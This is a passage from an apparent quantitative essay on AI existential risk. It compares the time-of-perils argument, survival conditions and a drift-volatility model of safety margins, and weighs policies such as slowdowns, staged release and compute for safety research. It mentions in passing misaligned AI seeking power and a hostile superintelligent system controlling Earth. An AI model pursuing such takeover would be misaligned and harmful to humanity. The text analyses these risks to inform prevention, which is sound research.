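In random escape, α can stay fixed and the safe state remains stable, so a catastrophe requires a run of bad luck large enough to overcome the pull back to that state. In Perrier's model, by contrast, α varies at random, and once it crosses the threshold, the system needs no further bad luck to leave the safe state.

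Since α has no path through time in the model, a 2 percent chance of crossing could refer to a year or a century, and there is no hazard rate to calculate. If a modeller gave α a new, independent value each year, the hazard would be constant. If α instead moved gradually and at random, the distance α_c − α would be a safety margin and the first-passage formulas would apply. Steady growth in computing power, one of Perrier's candidates for α, would then be a drift towards the boundary.

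Such a margin would understate the danger near the threshold, because random escape becomes easier as the stable state weakens. For a fold, the exponent in the escape rate is proportional to the distance from the threshold raised to the power 1.5. Halving the distance therefore reduces an exponent of 10 to 3.5 and makes escape about 450 times as likely per year. A system with even a little noise will probably leave its safe state before α reaches the critical value.

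Rate-induced tipping needs neither noise nor a critical value of α. Ashwin and colleagues show that, in a simple linear model, a system following a steadily moving stable state lags behind it by a distance equal to the state's speed divided by the system's recovery rate. The system tips if this lag exceeds a critical distance. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) raises the question of whether most tipping in nature is of this kind.

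The same calculation applies to safeguards that have to keep up with advancing AI. In the example with a recovery speed of 0.28 a year, suppose that growing capabilities reduce the margin by 0.1 each year. The margin then settles at 0.64 instead of 1, and the hazard from random escape rises to about 3 percent a year. If growing capabilities reduced the margin by more than 0.28 a year, it would reach zero even without random shocks.

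## Testing the time-of-perils argument

Many people who work on existential risk believe that the risk this century is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. These beliefs are hard to reconcile in the Simple Model, where cutting this century's risk by 10 percent is worth 0.1v, or a tenth of the value of one century, however high the risk is. They can both be true under the time-of-perils hypothesis, in which risk soon falls to a very low level, so surviving the dangerous period secures a very long future.

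### How short the peril must be

*High risk, low reward* adds the time-of-perils hypothesis to the Simple Model. Risk stays at r for N centuries, including this one, then drops to a much lower level s and stays there. Once risk has fallen to s, the future is worth V_safe = v(1 − s)/s.

An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Multiplying fr by the value of a world that survives the century gives the value of the action:

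fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f · r(1 − r)^(N−1) · V_safe.

The first term is the gain during the perilous centuries, and it is always less than fv, the value of the same action in the Simple Model. The second term, which Thorstad calls the "crucial factor", is the gain from the safe centuries, and only it can be astronomically large. The table gives the value of a 10 percent cut when the risk during the peril is 20 percent a century.

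| Later risk per century | Peril of 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

Thorstad concludes that the time-of-perils argument works only if the peril is short and the later risk is very low. If the peril lasts 50 centuries, or if the later risk is even 1 percent a century, he finds it hard to see how any further change to the model could make reducing the risk very valuable. He compares facing a 20 percent chance of dying each day for a weekend with facing it for a year. Someone facing the weekend should spend heavily on staying alive, but someone facing the year will almost certainly die anyway and should try to enjoy the time left.

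The formula also implies that a higher present risk can strengthen the case for action. The factor r(1 − r)^(N−1) is largest when r = 1/N, so the value of the action rises with the risk up to 50 percent a century if the peril lasts two centuries, but only up to 10 percent if it lasts ten.

### Reasons to expect the fall

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall. One is that humanity will grow wiser. Ord hopes it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, as people do when they grow up. Thorstad replies that these changes would be too small to reduce risk that much. A country with 5 percent of the world's population already has reason to protect that 5 percent. If it merged into a world government, its constituency would grow twentyfold, so existential risk would become at most twenty times as important to it, whereas a fall in risk from 20 percent to 0.01 percent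 is a 2,000-fold reduction.

A second reason comes from economics. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a *Kuznets curve*. Thorstad considers Leopold Aschenbrenner's early version of this argument one of the best for the hypothesis. But in that version, risk comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technologies. Safety technologies can also be dangerous, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can deflect them towards it. And the argument assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer that others paid.

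Others expect safety to come from settling space. Thorstad agrees that settlements on other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 a century, compared with 1 in 6 for total existential risk. A few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop an AI system that had taken control of Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but they are thousands of years in the future, and the time-of-perils argument requires the period of high risk to be short.

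Many people expect aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what its developers intend, to end the peril by protecting humanity against every other danger. The paper sets this reason aside, although it is the one that matters most for AI risk. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, lists 18 premises that a strong version of this view may need, including that some misaligned systems will seek power, that an aligned system could solve the remaining risks, and that the resulting future would be good. The organisation considers it reasonable to have a low credence that all 18 are true, possibly below 1 percent, although it does not defend a figure for any single premise.

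A long list of premises makes almost any view look improbable. If the argument's 18 premises were independent and each had a probability of 80 percent, their joint probability would be 1.8 percent. But they are not independent, and a pessimist has already accepted the ones about high present risk. Others concern ethics and do not affect whether risk will fall. The chance that AI ends the peril, given that the peril exists, could therefore be far higher than the chance that all 18 premises are true. Carl Shulman, a researcher quoted by Rethink Priorities, thinks civilisation is more than 50 percent likely to reach a robustly safe state.

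### How much credence is enough

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that the time-of-perils hypothesis can support the case for reducing risk even if it is improbable. If a 1 percent chance of an enormous future makes the expected stakes enormous, calling the arguments for a time of perils "inconclusive" does not refute that case. Thorstad had already conceded in a forum discussion that, on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils gives risk reduction astronomical value.

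In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a December 2025 blog post, Thorstad replies that a strong version of the hypothesis combines the claims that risk is now 10 to 20 percent a century, that it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for a million years or more. He does not think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1 percent, or even near 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵, and he wants substantive arguments for any such figure. He argues that anyone can invent hypotheses with enormous stakes, such as a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever. Yetter-Chappell answers that a time of perils is far more credible than that.

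In this formula, the value of reducing risk depends heavily on the credence given to the time-of-perils hypothesis. Suppose that risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and then falls by five orders of magnitude. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk is then worth about 8,000v. At a credence of 1 percent, this scenario adds 80v to the cut's expected value. At a credence of 1 in 100,000, it adds 0.08v, which is less than the cut is worth in the Simple Model. Yetter-Chappell is right that weak evidence does not justify ignoring the hypothesis, but anyone who relies on it still has to defend a specific credence.

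Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum have tried to estimate how likely risk is to fall by asking how it usually behaves over time. One argued that risk must have been low for most of history, because humanity survived, so if it is high now, it can either stay high or fall again, and neither seems much stranger than the other. Another replied that the likelihood of a fall depends on the process that risk follows. If risk follows a rising trend or changes only in rare jumps, it will probably stay high, and if it follows a random walk, it has no tendency to return to its old level. But if the supply of dangerous technologies runs out, even a random walk would eventually settle. These arguments make it hard to justify an extremely low credence in a fall from general considerations alone, but they do not show that the fall will be large or soon.

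### More than one peril

A world that escapes one dangerous period may enter another. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* generalises the Simple Model so that risk and value can vary in any way from year to year and a cut in risk can last any number of years. It calls each dangerous period a "great filter", and the time of perils is the case with only one.

In one set of calculations, an action removes one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years, and every year of survival is equally valuable. With the report's default settings, the action is worth about 18 times as much in a time of perils as under constant risk. A second filter reduces its value by 18 percent in the report's table, although the usual reduction given in the text is about 25 percent. A reduction of this size makes sense, because a filter that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving removes a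 fifth of the value of everything after it.

If the action's benefits last 2,000 years, adding the second filter instead raises the action's value by 22 percent, because the action also lowers the risk during that filter. Muñoz Morán doubts that many actions have effects that last more than 50 years, so the case in which the second filter reduces the action's value is probably more relevant.

The same calculations include a case in which risk declines exponentially instead of dropping suddenly. The five-year action is then worth only 5 percent more than under constant risk. This supports Thorstad's point that the fall in risk has to come soon, although the figure depends on the rate of decline that Muñoz Morán chose.

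One or two more filters would therefore not threaten the argument much, but an endless series would. If humanity faced a filter every 600 years and had an 80 percent chance of surviving each one, it would have an 11 percent chance of lasting 6,000 years and no chance of lasting forever.

### The condition for surviving for ever

Permanent survival is possible exactly when the cumulative hazard over all future time is finite. The same condition applies to a model that works in centuries. If century i carries a risk rᵢ below 100 percent, the chance of surviving every century is

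(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

and this product is above zero exactly when r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite.

Because 1 − r is never greater than e^(−r), the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks. If the sum is infinite, the product is therefore zero. If the sum is finite, the risks after some century add up to less than one half. The chance that a catastrophe happens after that point cannot exceed that total, so a world that reaches that century has at least an even chance of surviving for ever.

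Ord's *existential security*, a state in which risk is low and stays low, meets this condition if risk keeps falling fast enough. *What is existential security*, a forum post that collects passages from *The Precipice*, gives his example. With a constant risk of 1 percent a century, humanity lasts 100 centuries on average. If the risk starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each century, the risks add up to only 10 percent, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is 90.46 percent.

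Ord thinks such a decline might be easier to achieve than it sounds. Better institutions and a better understanding of the dangers would reduce risk in many centuries at once, so constant effort could make risk fall over time. These are reasons to think security is achievable, but they do not meet Thorstad's demand for evidence that humanity will reach it soon.

The condition is exact only for an unlimited future. Suppose the risk is 1 percent in the first century, half of 1 percent in the second, a third of 1 percent in the third, and so on. These risks add up to infinity, so catastrophe is eventually certain, but the chance of surviving the next billion years is still about 85 percent. *What is existential security* makes a similar point about a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year. If the universe becomes uninhabitable in a trillion years, the total risk by then is about 1 percent.

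Sandberg and Armstrong apply the condition to backup copies. If each copy independently faces a 10 percent yearly risk, the chance of losing all N in a year is 10^(−N). If the number of copies after t years is the base-10 logarithm of t, the yearly risk of losing them all is 1/t and the sum is infinite, so eventual loss is certain. If the number is the base-5 logarithm, that risk falls roughly as 1/t^1.43 and the sum is finite, which leaves a chance of lasting forever. After a million years, the first policy requires six copies and the second about nine.

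The copies need not be fully independent. If half of them always share the same fate, about twice as many are enough, and the number still has to grow only logarithmically. Thorstad's doubt about colonies on Mars concerns a common-mode risk, because a hostile superintelligent system could threaten all the settlements at once. *Survival Strategies* distinguishes survival by "being many" from survival by "being smart", and argues that a civilisation, as a single entity, has to rely on being smart.

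The condition also applies when the hazard rate moves at random, as in the forum debate. Suppose the logarithm of the hazard rate is a diffusion with constant drift and volatility. With no drift, the hazard keeps returning to its present level and spends unlimited time there, so catastrophe is certain. With any downward drift, the cumulative hazard is finite. This is a standard theorem applied to the debate, not a published finding about existential risk. A forecaster who treats risk as a random walk therefore still has to decide whether it trends downward.

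### Getting through the danger faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether faster technological progress makes survival more or less likely. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. The cumulative hazard is then the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

H = ∫ δ(A)/(dA/dt) dA,

where δ(A) is the hazard rate at level A and dA/dt is the speed of progress. Doubling the speed at every level halves H. If the dangerous levels would take 50 years to pass at a hazard of 1 percent a year, the risk is 39 percent. If they take 25 years, it is 22 percent.

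The acceleration would make the world leave the dangerous levels sooner. It would also make the hazard rate rise sooner, so people living through it might think it had made the world more dangerous. If H is infinite, catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary acceleration. Stopping progress altogether makes catastrophe certain, because the world then stays forever at a level with some hazard.

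This model does not explain why advanced technology should be safe, so the paper's second model adds a government that can give up consumption to lower the hazard. As technology makes people richer, the government gives up more consumption for safety. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough (a coefficient of relative risk aversion above 1), the hazard eventually falls fast enough for permanent survival to be possible. In the paper's simulation, the hazard is now about 0.1 percent a year, rises for about 25 more years and then declines. The chance of permanent survival is about 65 percent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by 0.7 percentage points.

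This version makes the hazard rise with technology instead of consumption, which answers one of Thorstad's objections but not the others. The model assumes that a society can always lower the hazard by spending the gains from new technology on safety, and that the society chooses the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that severe and lasting policy failures could reverse their conclusion.

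The conclusion also depends on acceleration speeding up everything that affects the hazard. Suppose the danger from AI grows as t^0.5 while independent safety measures divide it by t². The hazard then falls as 1/t^1.5, and permanent survival is possible. If faster AI development makes the danger grow as t^1.5 but safety measures still divide it by t², the hazard falls only as 1/t^0.5 and catastrophe is certain. The argument for speed is therefore weak for AI if extra investment advances capabilities more than safeguards.

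The argument also fails if the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. If this hazard is proportional to the speed of progress, like Gan's step hazard, the total risk is the same at any pace. If the hazard rises more than proportionally, acceleration increases the total risk unless it also leads to enough extra spending on safety. In both cases, stopping altogether is the safest choice.

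The boundary model behaves like the proportional case if progress increases drift and variance by the same factor, because the lifetime risk depends only on their ratio. If both fell to zero, the margin in the running example would stay at 1 forever. If acceleration doubled the variance but left the drift unchanged, the lifetime risk would rise from 20.2 to 44.9 percent.

### What a boundary model adds

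A boundary model can produce a time of perils without a separate assumption that risk will fall. The running example has the same drift and the same volatility in every year, but its risk changes dramatically from one century to the next:

| Century | Risk, given survival so far |
|---|---|
| First | 19.9% |
| Second | 0.34% |
| Third | 0.02% |
| Fourth | 0.002% |

The first figure is almost the same as Thorstad's pessimistic 20 percent. By the fourth century the risk has fallen by about four orders of magnitude, which is at the lower end of the drop he says a strong time of perils requires. These figures come from applying the standard first-passage formula to illustrative numbers and are not evidence that AI risk will fall this way.

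Modest growth in the margin produces the steep fall in risk. If the margin grows in proportion to time, later risk falls almost exponentially, because exhausting it would take an increasingly improbable run of bad luck. Someone who finds a two-thousandfold fall in risk implausible might therefore accept the assumption that produces it, that safeguards improve slightly faster than the demands on them.

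That assumption needs as much defence as the original hypothesis, because the drift has to stay positive on average forever. Suppose the drift falls to zero after a century, when the margin is 6. The risk of catastrophe is then 1.6 percent over the next century and 45 percent over the next thousand years, and catastrophe is eventually certain. If the drift instead turned to −0.05 a year, the margin would last another 120 years on average. Thorstad's question of why risk should fall and stay low becomes the question of why safeguards should keep outpacing the dangers.

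The other requirement is that there is no *residual hazard*, a steady rate of catastrophes that does not depend on the size of the margin. Any such rate makes the cumulative hazard infinite. It also limits the value of a world that escapes the boundary. Such a world lasts about 100 centuries on average if the residual hazard is 1 percent a century, and about 10,000 centuries if it is 0.01 percent, which is close to Ord's estimate for natural risks.

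If the starting margin in the running example were 10 percent larger, the lifetime risk would fall from 20.2 to 17.2 percent. The extra 3 percentage points of survival are worth about 3v if the later residual hazard is 1 percent a century, and about 300v if it is 0.01 percent. By comparison, cutting one century's risk by 10 percent in the Simple Model is worth 0.1v.

However, the cut lowers the risk for a single century, whereas the larger margin helps in every later year because nothing in this model makes it wear off. If safeguards tend to return to a normal level, much of the benefit could disappear. The comparison also does not show which intervention costs less.

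A closer comparison uses Thorstad's time-of-perils formula with a one-century peril and a risk of 20.2 percent. A 10 percent cut in that risk is worth 2v if the later risk is 1 percent a century and 202v if it is 0.01 percent. Most of the difference between 0.1v and 3v therefore comes from both models' assumption that the world is safer after the peril. The boundary model adds only the remaining factor of about 1.5, because a 10 percent larger margin cuts the lifetime risk by a relative 15 percent.

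Pessimism also has a different effect in the boundary model, where the value of a larger margin first rises with the lifetime risk and then falls. With a later residual hazard of 1 percent a century, a 10 percent larger margin is worth 0.6v when the lifetime risk is 2 percent and 3v when it is 20 percent. The value peaks at 3.5v when the risk is about 39 percent and drops to 0.9v at 90 percent. If the drift is zero or negative, a larger margin can only delay the catastrophe.

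## Choosing between lower volatility and better drift

A government that accepted the boundary model could lower the lifetime risk by widening the safety margin, raising the margin's drift or reducing its volatility. Equal percentage changes in these do not have equal effects, and sometimes reducing volatility makes catastrophe more likely. The comparisons below apply theorems about diffusions to illustrative numbers, and are not published findings about AI except where a named paper models AI development directly.

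### Why volatility counts twice

When the drift μ is positive, the lifetime risk is exp(−2μx/σ²), where x is the margin and σ is the volatility. Because the volatility is squared, cutting it by 1 percent reduces the risk about as much as raising the drift by 2 percent.

In the running example the exponent is 1.6. Raising the drift by 10 percent increases it to 1.76, and the lifetime risk falls from 20.2 to 17.2 percent. Cutting the volatility by 10 percent instead divides the exponent by 0.9², which raises it to 1.98 and lowers the risk to 13.9 percent. The advantage of lower volatility is even greater over ten years.

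| Change to the running example | Risk within 10 years | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 20.2% |
| Drift 10 percent higher | 7.4% | 17.2% |
| Starting margin 10 percent larger | 6.0% | 17.2% |
| Volatility 10 percent lower | 5.1% | 13.9% |

Drift matters so little over a decade because it can lower the risk only by changing where paths end, and in ten years it moves the average end point by just 0.5. Huang proves in *STAT253/317 Lecture 25* that once the start and end of a diffusion's path are known, the probabilities of what happened in between do not depend on the drift. If the margin could pass through zero, a path that began at x and ended at y after T years would have touched zero on the way with probability exp(−2xy/(σ²T)), which does not contain μ. For a path that goes from 1 to 0.25 in ten years, that probability is 45 percent at a volatility of 0.25 and 37 percent at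 0.225.

The factor of two applies to percentage changes, which can mislead when the drift is close to zero. If the drift were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the lifetime risk would be 73 percent. Cutting volatility by 10 percent would lower it to 67 percent, but adding 0.005 a year to the drift would lower it to 62 percent. In the running example, adding 0.005 raises the drift by only 10 percent and reduces the risk less than the 10 percent cut in volatility does.

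The factor of two also holds when shocks are proportional to the margin, if the average growth rate m replaces the drift. With m at 5 percent a year, the lifetime risk was 55 percent. Raising m by a tenth reduces the risk to 47 percent, while reducing volatility by a tenth lowers it to 38 percent. If m is 3 percent, catastrophe is certain at a volatility of 0.25, but reducing volatility by a tenth, to 0.225, gives the world a 17 percent chance of surviving forever.

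### Giving up drift for stability

A 10 percent cut in volatility is worth making if it lowers the drift by less than 19 percent, because μ/σ² still rises. Insurers face this kind of trade when they buy reinsurance, which means paying another company to cover a share of their claims. Their reserves then fluctuate less, but the reinsurer's profit reduces their drift.

*A Note on Applications of Stochastic Ordering to Control Problems in Insurance* (Bäuerle and Bayraktar, 2012) derives the share of claims an insurer should keep to minimise its chance of ruin. If the reinsurer's profit margin is at least twice the insurer's, the insurer should keep all its claims, which is the same factor of two as before. If the reinsurer's margin is one and a half times the insurer's, the insurer should pass on a third of its claims, which halves its drift and cuts its volatility by a third. In the running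 example, the same changes would lower the lifetime risk from 20.2 to 16.5 percent and the ten-year risk from 8.2 to 2.2 percent.

Pestien and Sudderth proved a general theorem about trade-offs between drift and volatility in *Continuous-Time Red and Black* (1985). A player starts between 0 and 1 and wants to reach 1. At every moment, the player chooses a drift μ and a volatility σ from a menu that may depend on the player's current position. To maximise the chance of reaching 1, the player should always choose the option with the largest μ/σ².

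Bäuerle and Bayraktar give a short proof for the problem of avoiding ruin. Speeding up or slowing down a process changes when it reaches zero, but not whether it ever does. They therefore run each process on its own clock, which advances one unit for each unit of variance the process accumulates. On these clocks, every process has a volatility of 1 and a drift of μ/σ². If all the processes receive the same shocks, the one with the largest μ/σ² at every point never falls below any of the others, so it can reach zero only if they do too.

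The theorem reduces a complicated planning problem to comparing the policies' μ/σ² at each margin. Suppose a government can choose between a fast policy, with a drift of 0.1 and a volatility of 0.35, and a cautious one, with a drift of 0.04 and a volatility of 0.2. The fast policy has a μ/σ² of 0.82 and the cautious one has 1.0, so the cautious policy is better at every margin and there is no reason to switch. Starting from a margin of 1, the lifetime risk is 13.5 percent under the cautious policy and 19.5 percent under the fast one. If the fast policy became less volatile once the margin was wide, the government should switch to it at the margin where its μ/σ² overtook the cautious policy's.

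Over a limited period, the danger of volatility depends heavily on the margin. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* finds that an investor far from the minimum level of wealth can take on much more exposure to shocks and still almost certainly survive to the end of the simulation, while the same increase near the minimum sharply reduces survival. In the running example, likewise, doubling the volatility raises the ten-year risk from 8 to 42 percent at a margin of 1, but only to 0.06 percent at a margin of 5. However, at a margin of 5 it also raises the lifetime risk from 0.03 to 13.5 percent, so a society with a wide margin could tolerate high volatility for decades without noticing the danger.

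### When volatility helps

So far the drift has been positive, or the only boundary has been catastrophe. Now suppose there is also a safe upper boundary at b, where the danger ends. UC San Diego's *MATH180C*, a set of lecture notes on random processes, gives a formula for reaching one boundary before the other. With catastrophe at zero, the chance of reaching safety first is

P(safe) = (1 − exp(−2μx/σ²))/(1 − exp(−2μb/σ²)).

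Put the starting margin at 1 and safety at 2, so that the two boundaries are equally far away.

| Drift | Chance of reaching safety, volatility 0.25 | Chance of reaching safety, volatility 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (towards safety) | 83% | 60% |
| −0.05 (towards catastrophe) | 17% | 40% |

As volatility increases, drift affects the result less, and the chance of success approaches x/b, the chance in a fair game. This helps a player whose odds are worse than fair and hurts one whose odds are better. In an example from UC San Diego, a trader buys a share at $100 and will sell it at either $110 or $95. In a fair game, the trader would have a one-third chance of selling at a profit. The share's upward drift raises that chance to 42 percent, and doubling the share's volatility would lower it to 35 percent.

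A version of this rule applies to gambling. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage found the best strategy for a gambler who needs a fixed sum and faces unfavourable odds (Schweinsberg 2018, *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*). The strategy, called *bold play*, is to stake everything on each bet, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. A gambler who has £10, needs £20 and bets on red at an American roulette table, where red wins 18 times in 38, has a 47 percent chance of success if he stakes it all at once. With £1 bets the chance is only 26 percent, because the casino's advantage accumulates over many bets. If the odds favoured the gambler by the same amount, £1 bets would succeed 74 percent of the time and a single £10 bet 53 percent.

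When stakes are limited, bold play may not be the best strategy, so even when a gamble is justified, the largest one available may not be the best. Suppose a gambler has £49, needs £100 and may bet at most £30. After losing £30, the gambler has £19, and three wins in a row can reach only £98. Losing a first bet of £29 would instead leave £20, and three wins could then reach £100. If each win is unlikely enough, the smaller bet is better. Schweinsberg proves that for some limits bold play is never the best strategy at unfavourable odds.

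A deadline also makes volatility more attractive to someone trying to reach safety. *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* shows that a player trying to reach a goal by a deadline should maximise both σ and μ/σ², if one choice achieves both. Bäuerle and Bayraktar's clock argument implies that someone who only wants to avoid catastrophe until a given date should instead combine the largest μ/σ² with the smallest σ. The best policy for a society trying to reach a permanent solution by 2040 may therefore differ from the best policy for one trying only to survive until then.

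Pessimists could use these results to argue for gambling on a risky project that might make AI permanently safe. With adverse drift, doubling the volatility in the example raises the chance of success by 23 percentage points. But with favourable drift it lowers that chance by 23 points, so the gamble improves the overall chance of success only if adverse drift is more likely than not. Doubling the volatility also makes early catastrophe more likely, raising the chance of catastrophe within two years from 1 to 19 percent when drift is adverse.

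The argument also assumes that the extra volatility adds as much upside as downside. A reckless release of a powerful AI system might create many more ways to lose control than to gain it, which would also worsen the drift. In the example, the gamble would still help unless the drift became more than four times as adverse. But the gamble also depends on a safe upper boundary within reach, which nobody has shown to exist.

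### When the drift is adverse or unknown

If the drift is adverse and there is no safe upper boundary, catastrophe is certain at any volatility, and the average time until it happens does not depend on volatility either. The margin starts at x and shrinks by |μ| a year on average, so the average time to catastrophe is x/|μ|. UC San Diego's formula for the average time to reach either boundary gives the same result when the upper boundary moves infinitely far away. At a drift of −0.05, the average is 20 years whatever the volatility, but the typical time varies a great deal with volatility.

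| Volatility | Average time to catastrophe | Half of catastrophes within | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 20 years | 17 years | 85% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 20 years | 12.5 years | 59% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 20 years | 6 years | 37% | 10% |

Nearly every history lasts at least a decade when volatility is low, whereas under high volatility a few very long histories keep up the average time to catastrophe. A society that hoped to use the time to reverse the drift would therefore want low volatility. Without that hope, it would gain no extra time on average by lowering volatility.

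Nobody knows the sign of the drift, and a short record of survival is weak evidence about it. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the drift is 0.05 and a 20 percent chance that it is −0.05. The lifetime risk is then 0.8 × 20.2 + 0.2 × 100, or 36 percent. Cutting volatility by 10 percent reduces the risk to 31 percent. A policy that made the drift positive in half the cases where it would otherwise be negative would raise the chance of positive drift to 90 percent and reduce the risk to 28 percent.

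Cutting volatility further cannot bring the lifetime risk below 20 percent, because there is a 20 percent chance that the drift is adverse, which makes catastrophe certain eventually. Halving the volatility would leave a risk of 20.1 percent. A policy that added 0.06 a year to the drift, whether favorable or adverse, would reduce the risk to 17 percent, because it would raise the adverse drift from −0.05 to 0.01 and make survival possible in that case too.

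The policy has to change the drift itself. Research that only convinced forecasters that the drift was probably positive would also move ten points of probability, but it would make nobody safer unless people acted differently as a result. The comparison also depends on the horizon. Over ten years, the 10 percent cut in volatility and the ten-point shift each lower the risk from 14.7 to about 11.4 percent.

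Another option is to respond faster when the drift turns adverse. In their model of AI agents in finance, Nagaraj and Lee treat the margin to a safety limit as a diffusion and distinguish two causes of failure. Ordinary fluctuations can exhaust the margin, with a probability that depends on the margin's width relative to the size of the fluctuations. A violation can also start a drift towards the limit, and the outcome depends on whether the control system detects and stops it in time.

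The same distinction applies to the margin for AI catastrophe. Suppose the drift suddenly becomes −0.2 a year. Ignoring fluctuations, a margin of 1 would last five years. If people took three years to notice and another to restore the old drift, the margin would fall to 0.2 and the lifetime risk would be 73 percent. If they did both in two years, the margin would be 0.6 and the risk 38 percent. Lower volatility would also help, because smaller fluctuations make a steady decline easier to detect.

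### Whether slowing down helps

Slowing every process equally only postpones the danger. If every process that moves the margin runs at half speed, the drift and the variance both halve. The drift-to-variance ratio stays at 0.8 and the lifetime risk stays at 20.2 percent, much as a slowdown leaves total step hazard unchanged in Gan's model. The ten-year risk falls from 8.2 to 3.1 percent, the same as the five-year risk without the slowdown. After a decade, the policy would seem to have prevented more than half of the catastrophes, even though it had only delayed them.

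The result is very different if capability progress slows but safety work keeps its pace. If the slowdown halves the variance and leaves the drift at 0.05, the lifetime risk falls from 20 to 4 percent. This could understate the benefit, because slower capability progress should also raise the drift. If safeguards improve by 0.15 a year and the demands on them grow by 0.10, halving the growth of demands doubles the drift to 0.10. With the variance also halved, the lifetime risk is then 0.2 percent.

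But safety researchers may need the most advanced models, as research tools and as systems to study. If the slowdown also cut the improvement in safeguards from 0.15 to 0.06 a year, the drift would fall to 0.01 and the lifetime risk would rise to 53 percent, even with half the variance. In this example, slowing down helps only if safeguards still improve at more than half their former rate.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the favourable case. Two companies choose how fast to advance their AI systems, while a safety threshold rises at a constant speed whatever they choose. There is no danger while the more advanced system is below the threshold. Above it, the hazard rate rises with the system's distance from the threshold, and the danger continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. If the system is 0.6 above the threshold and the threshold rises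 by 0.3 a year, the danger ends after a two-year pause.

This margin does not move randomly, so volatility has no role, and a pause helps only under the assumption that safety continues to advance without new AI models. Fudenberg and Koh also ask whether profit-maximising companies would slow down voluntarily. When the hazard is low, they race. When it is high, racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium, but there is one in which the leader waits for safety. At intermediate levels, both equilibria are possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if a company can hide its internal progress, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

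### Matching policies to parameters

Staged release, in which a developer expands a system's abilities or its number of users in small steps, mainly reduces volatility. If a developer replaces one large leap a year with four equal quarterly steps, and the surprise in each step is proportional to its size, each surprise has a quarter of the old standard deviation and a sixteenth of the variance. If the surprises are also independent, the variance for the whole year falls to a quarter and the volatility halves. In the running example, the lifetime risk would drop from 20.2 to 0.2 percent if these leaps were the only source of volatility.

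Such a large improvement is unlikely, because the same hidden flaw might affect all four steps. If the surprises in the steps have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 62.5 percent of its old value, and the lifetime risk falls only to 7.7 percent. If they are perfectly correlated, dividing the leap into steps doesn't reduce the risk unless the developer learns enough from an early step to stop before the next one.

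A speed limit caps how far a developer may scale up a technology in each period. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a limit that the regulator revises as it learns. People can learn about a technology by scaling it up, which is irreversible in their model, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. The developer may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm. They prove that the regulator should make the limit follow the path it would choose for the technology if it were in control. This gives the best worst-case result across all the ways the developer might learn and all the developer preferences they consider.

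A company under such a limit can still go more slowly if its private information justifies it. It would want to keep the option to stop if bad news arrived, and society benefits from that caution too. Their model has no diffusion and no safety margin, so its case for speed limits rests on learning and irreversibility, not on a lower σ. In an extension, waiting also gives society time to make a dangerous technology safe, and doing so may be harder at larger scales. In a boundary model, scaling up too fast would then reduce the drift.

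Alignment research can change the drift, the margin, or the volatility. If it continually produces methods that work on the next generation of models, it raises the drift. A single breakthrough widens the margin once, and a method that stops working on more capable systems widens it only temporarily. Research that makes models behave more predictably would reduce volatility. It can also have the opposite effect if its results help developers build more capable systems.

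Safety research competes for computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether a laboratory should take it from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the pace of AI development unchanged. If customers give up the equivalent of about two months of services during the takeoff period, and the laboratory concentrates the extra safety work early, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's model falls from 75 to 51 percent, or to 14 percent if it starts at 25 percent. Gan models a hazard rate rather than a boundary. In a boundary model, the closest equivalent to taking computing power from customers is a higher drift without a slowdown.

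With this budget, also cutting capability research reduces the probability by less than one further percentage point in Gan's tests. It also harms customers by delaying both better models and the computing power that capability research would release once it was finished. Slowing down is the less harmful way to get safety research if little of that computing power could serve customers, or if capability research uses a very large share of the total. The better policy for a government therefore depends partly on facts about data centres that are unrelated to μ/σ².

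Resilience measures include backup power supplies, stocks of essential goods and plans for running institutions without AI. Reserves widen the margin. Measures that make every shock 10 percent smaller cut volatility and so lower the lifetime risk to 13.9 percent. But good resilience measures soften only the bad shocks, which also raises the drift. If shocks came once a year and only the bad ones became 10 percent smaller, the lifetime risk would fall to roughly 12 percent. Rules that delay new safeguards as much as new dangers do not raise the drift in this way.

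### The loss of warning shots

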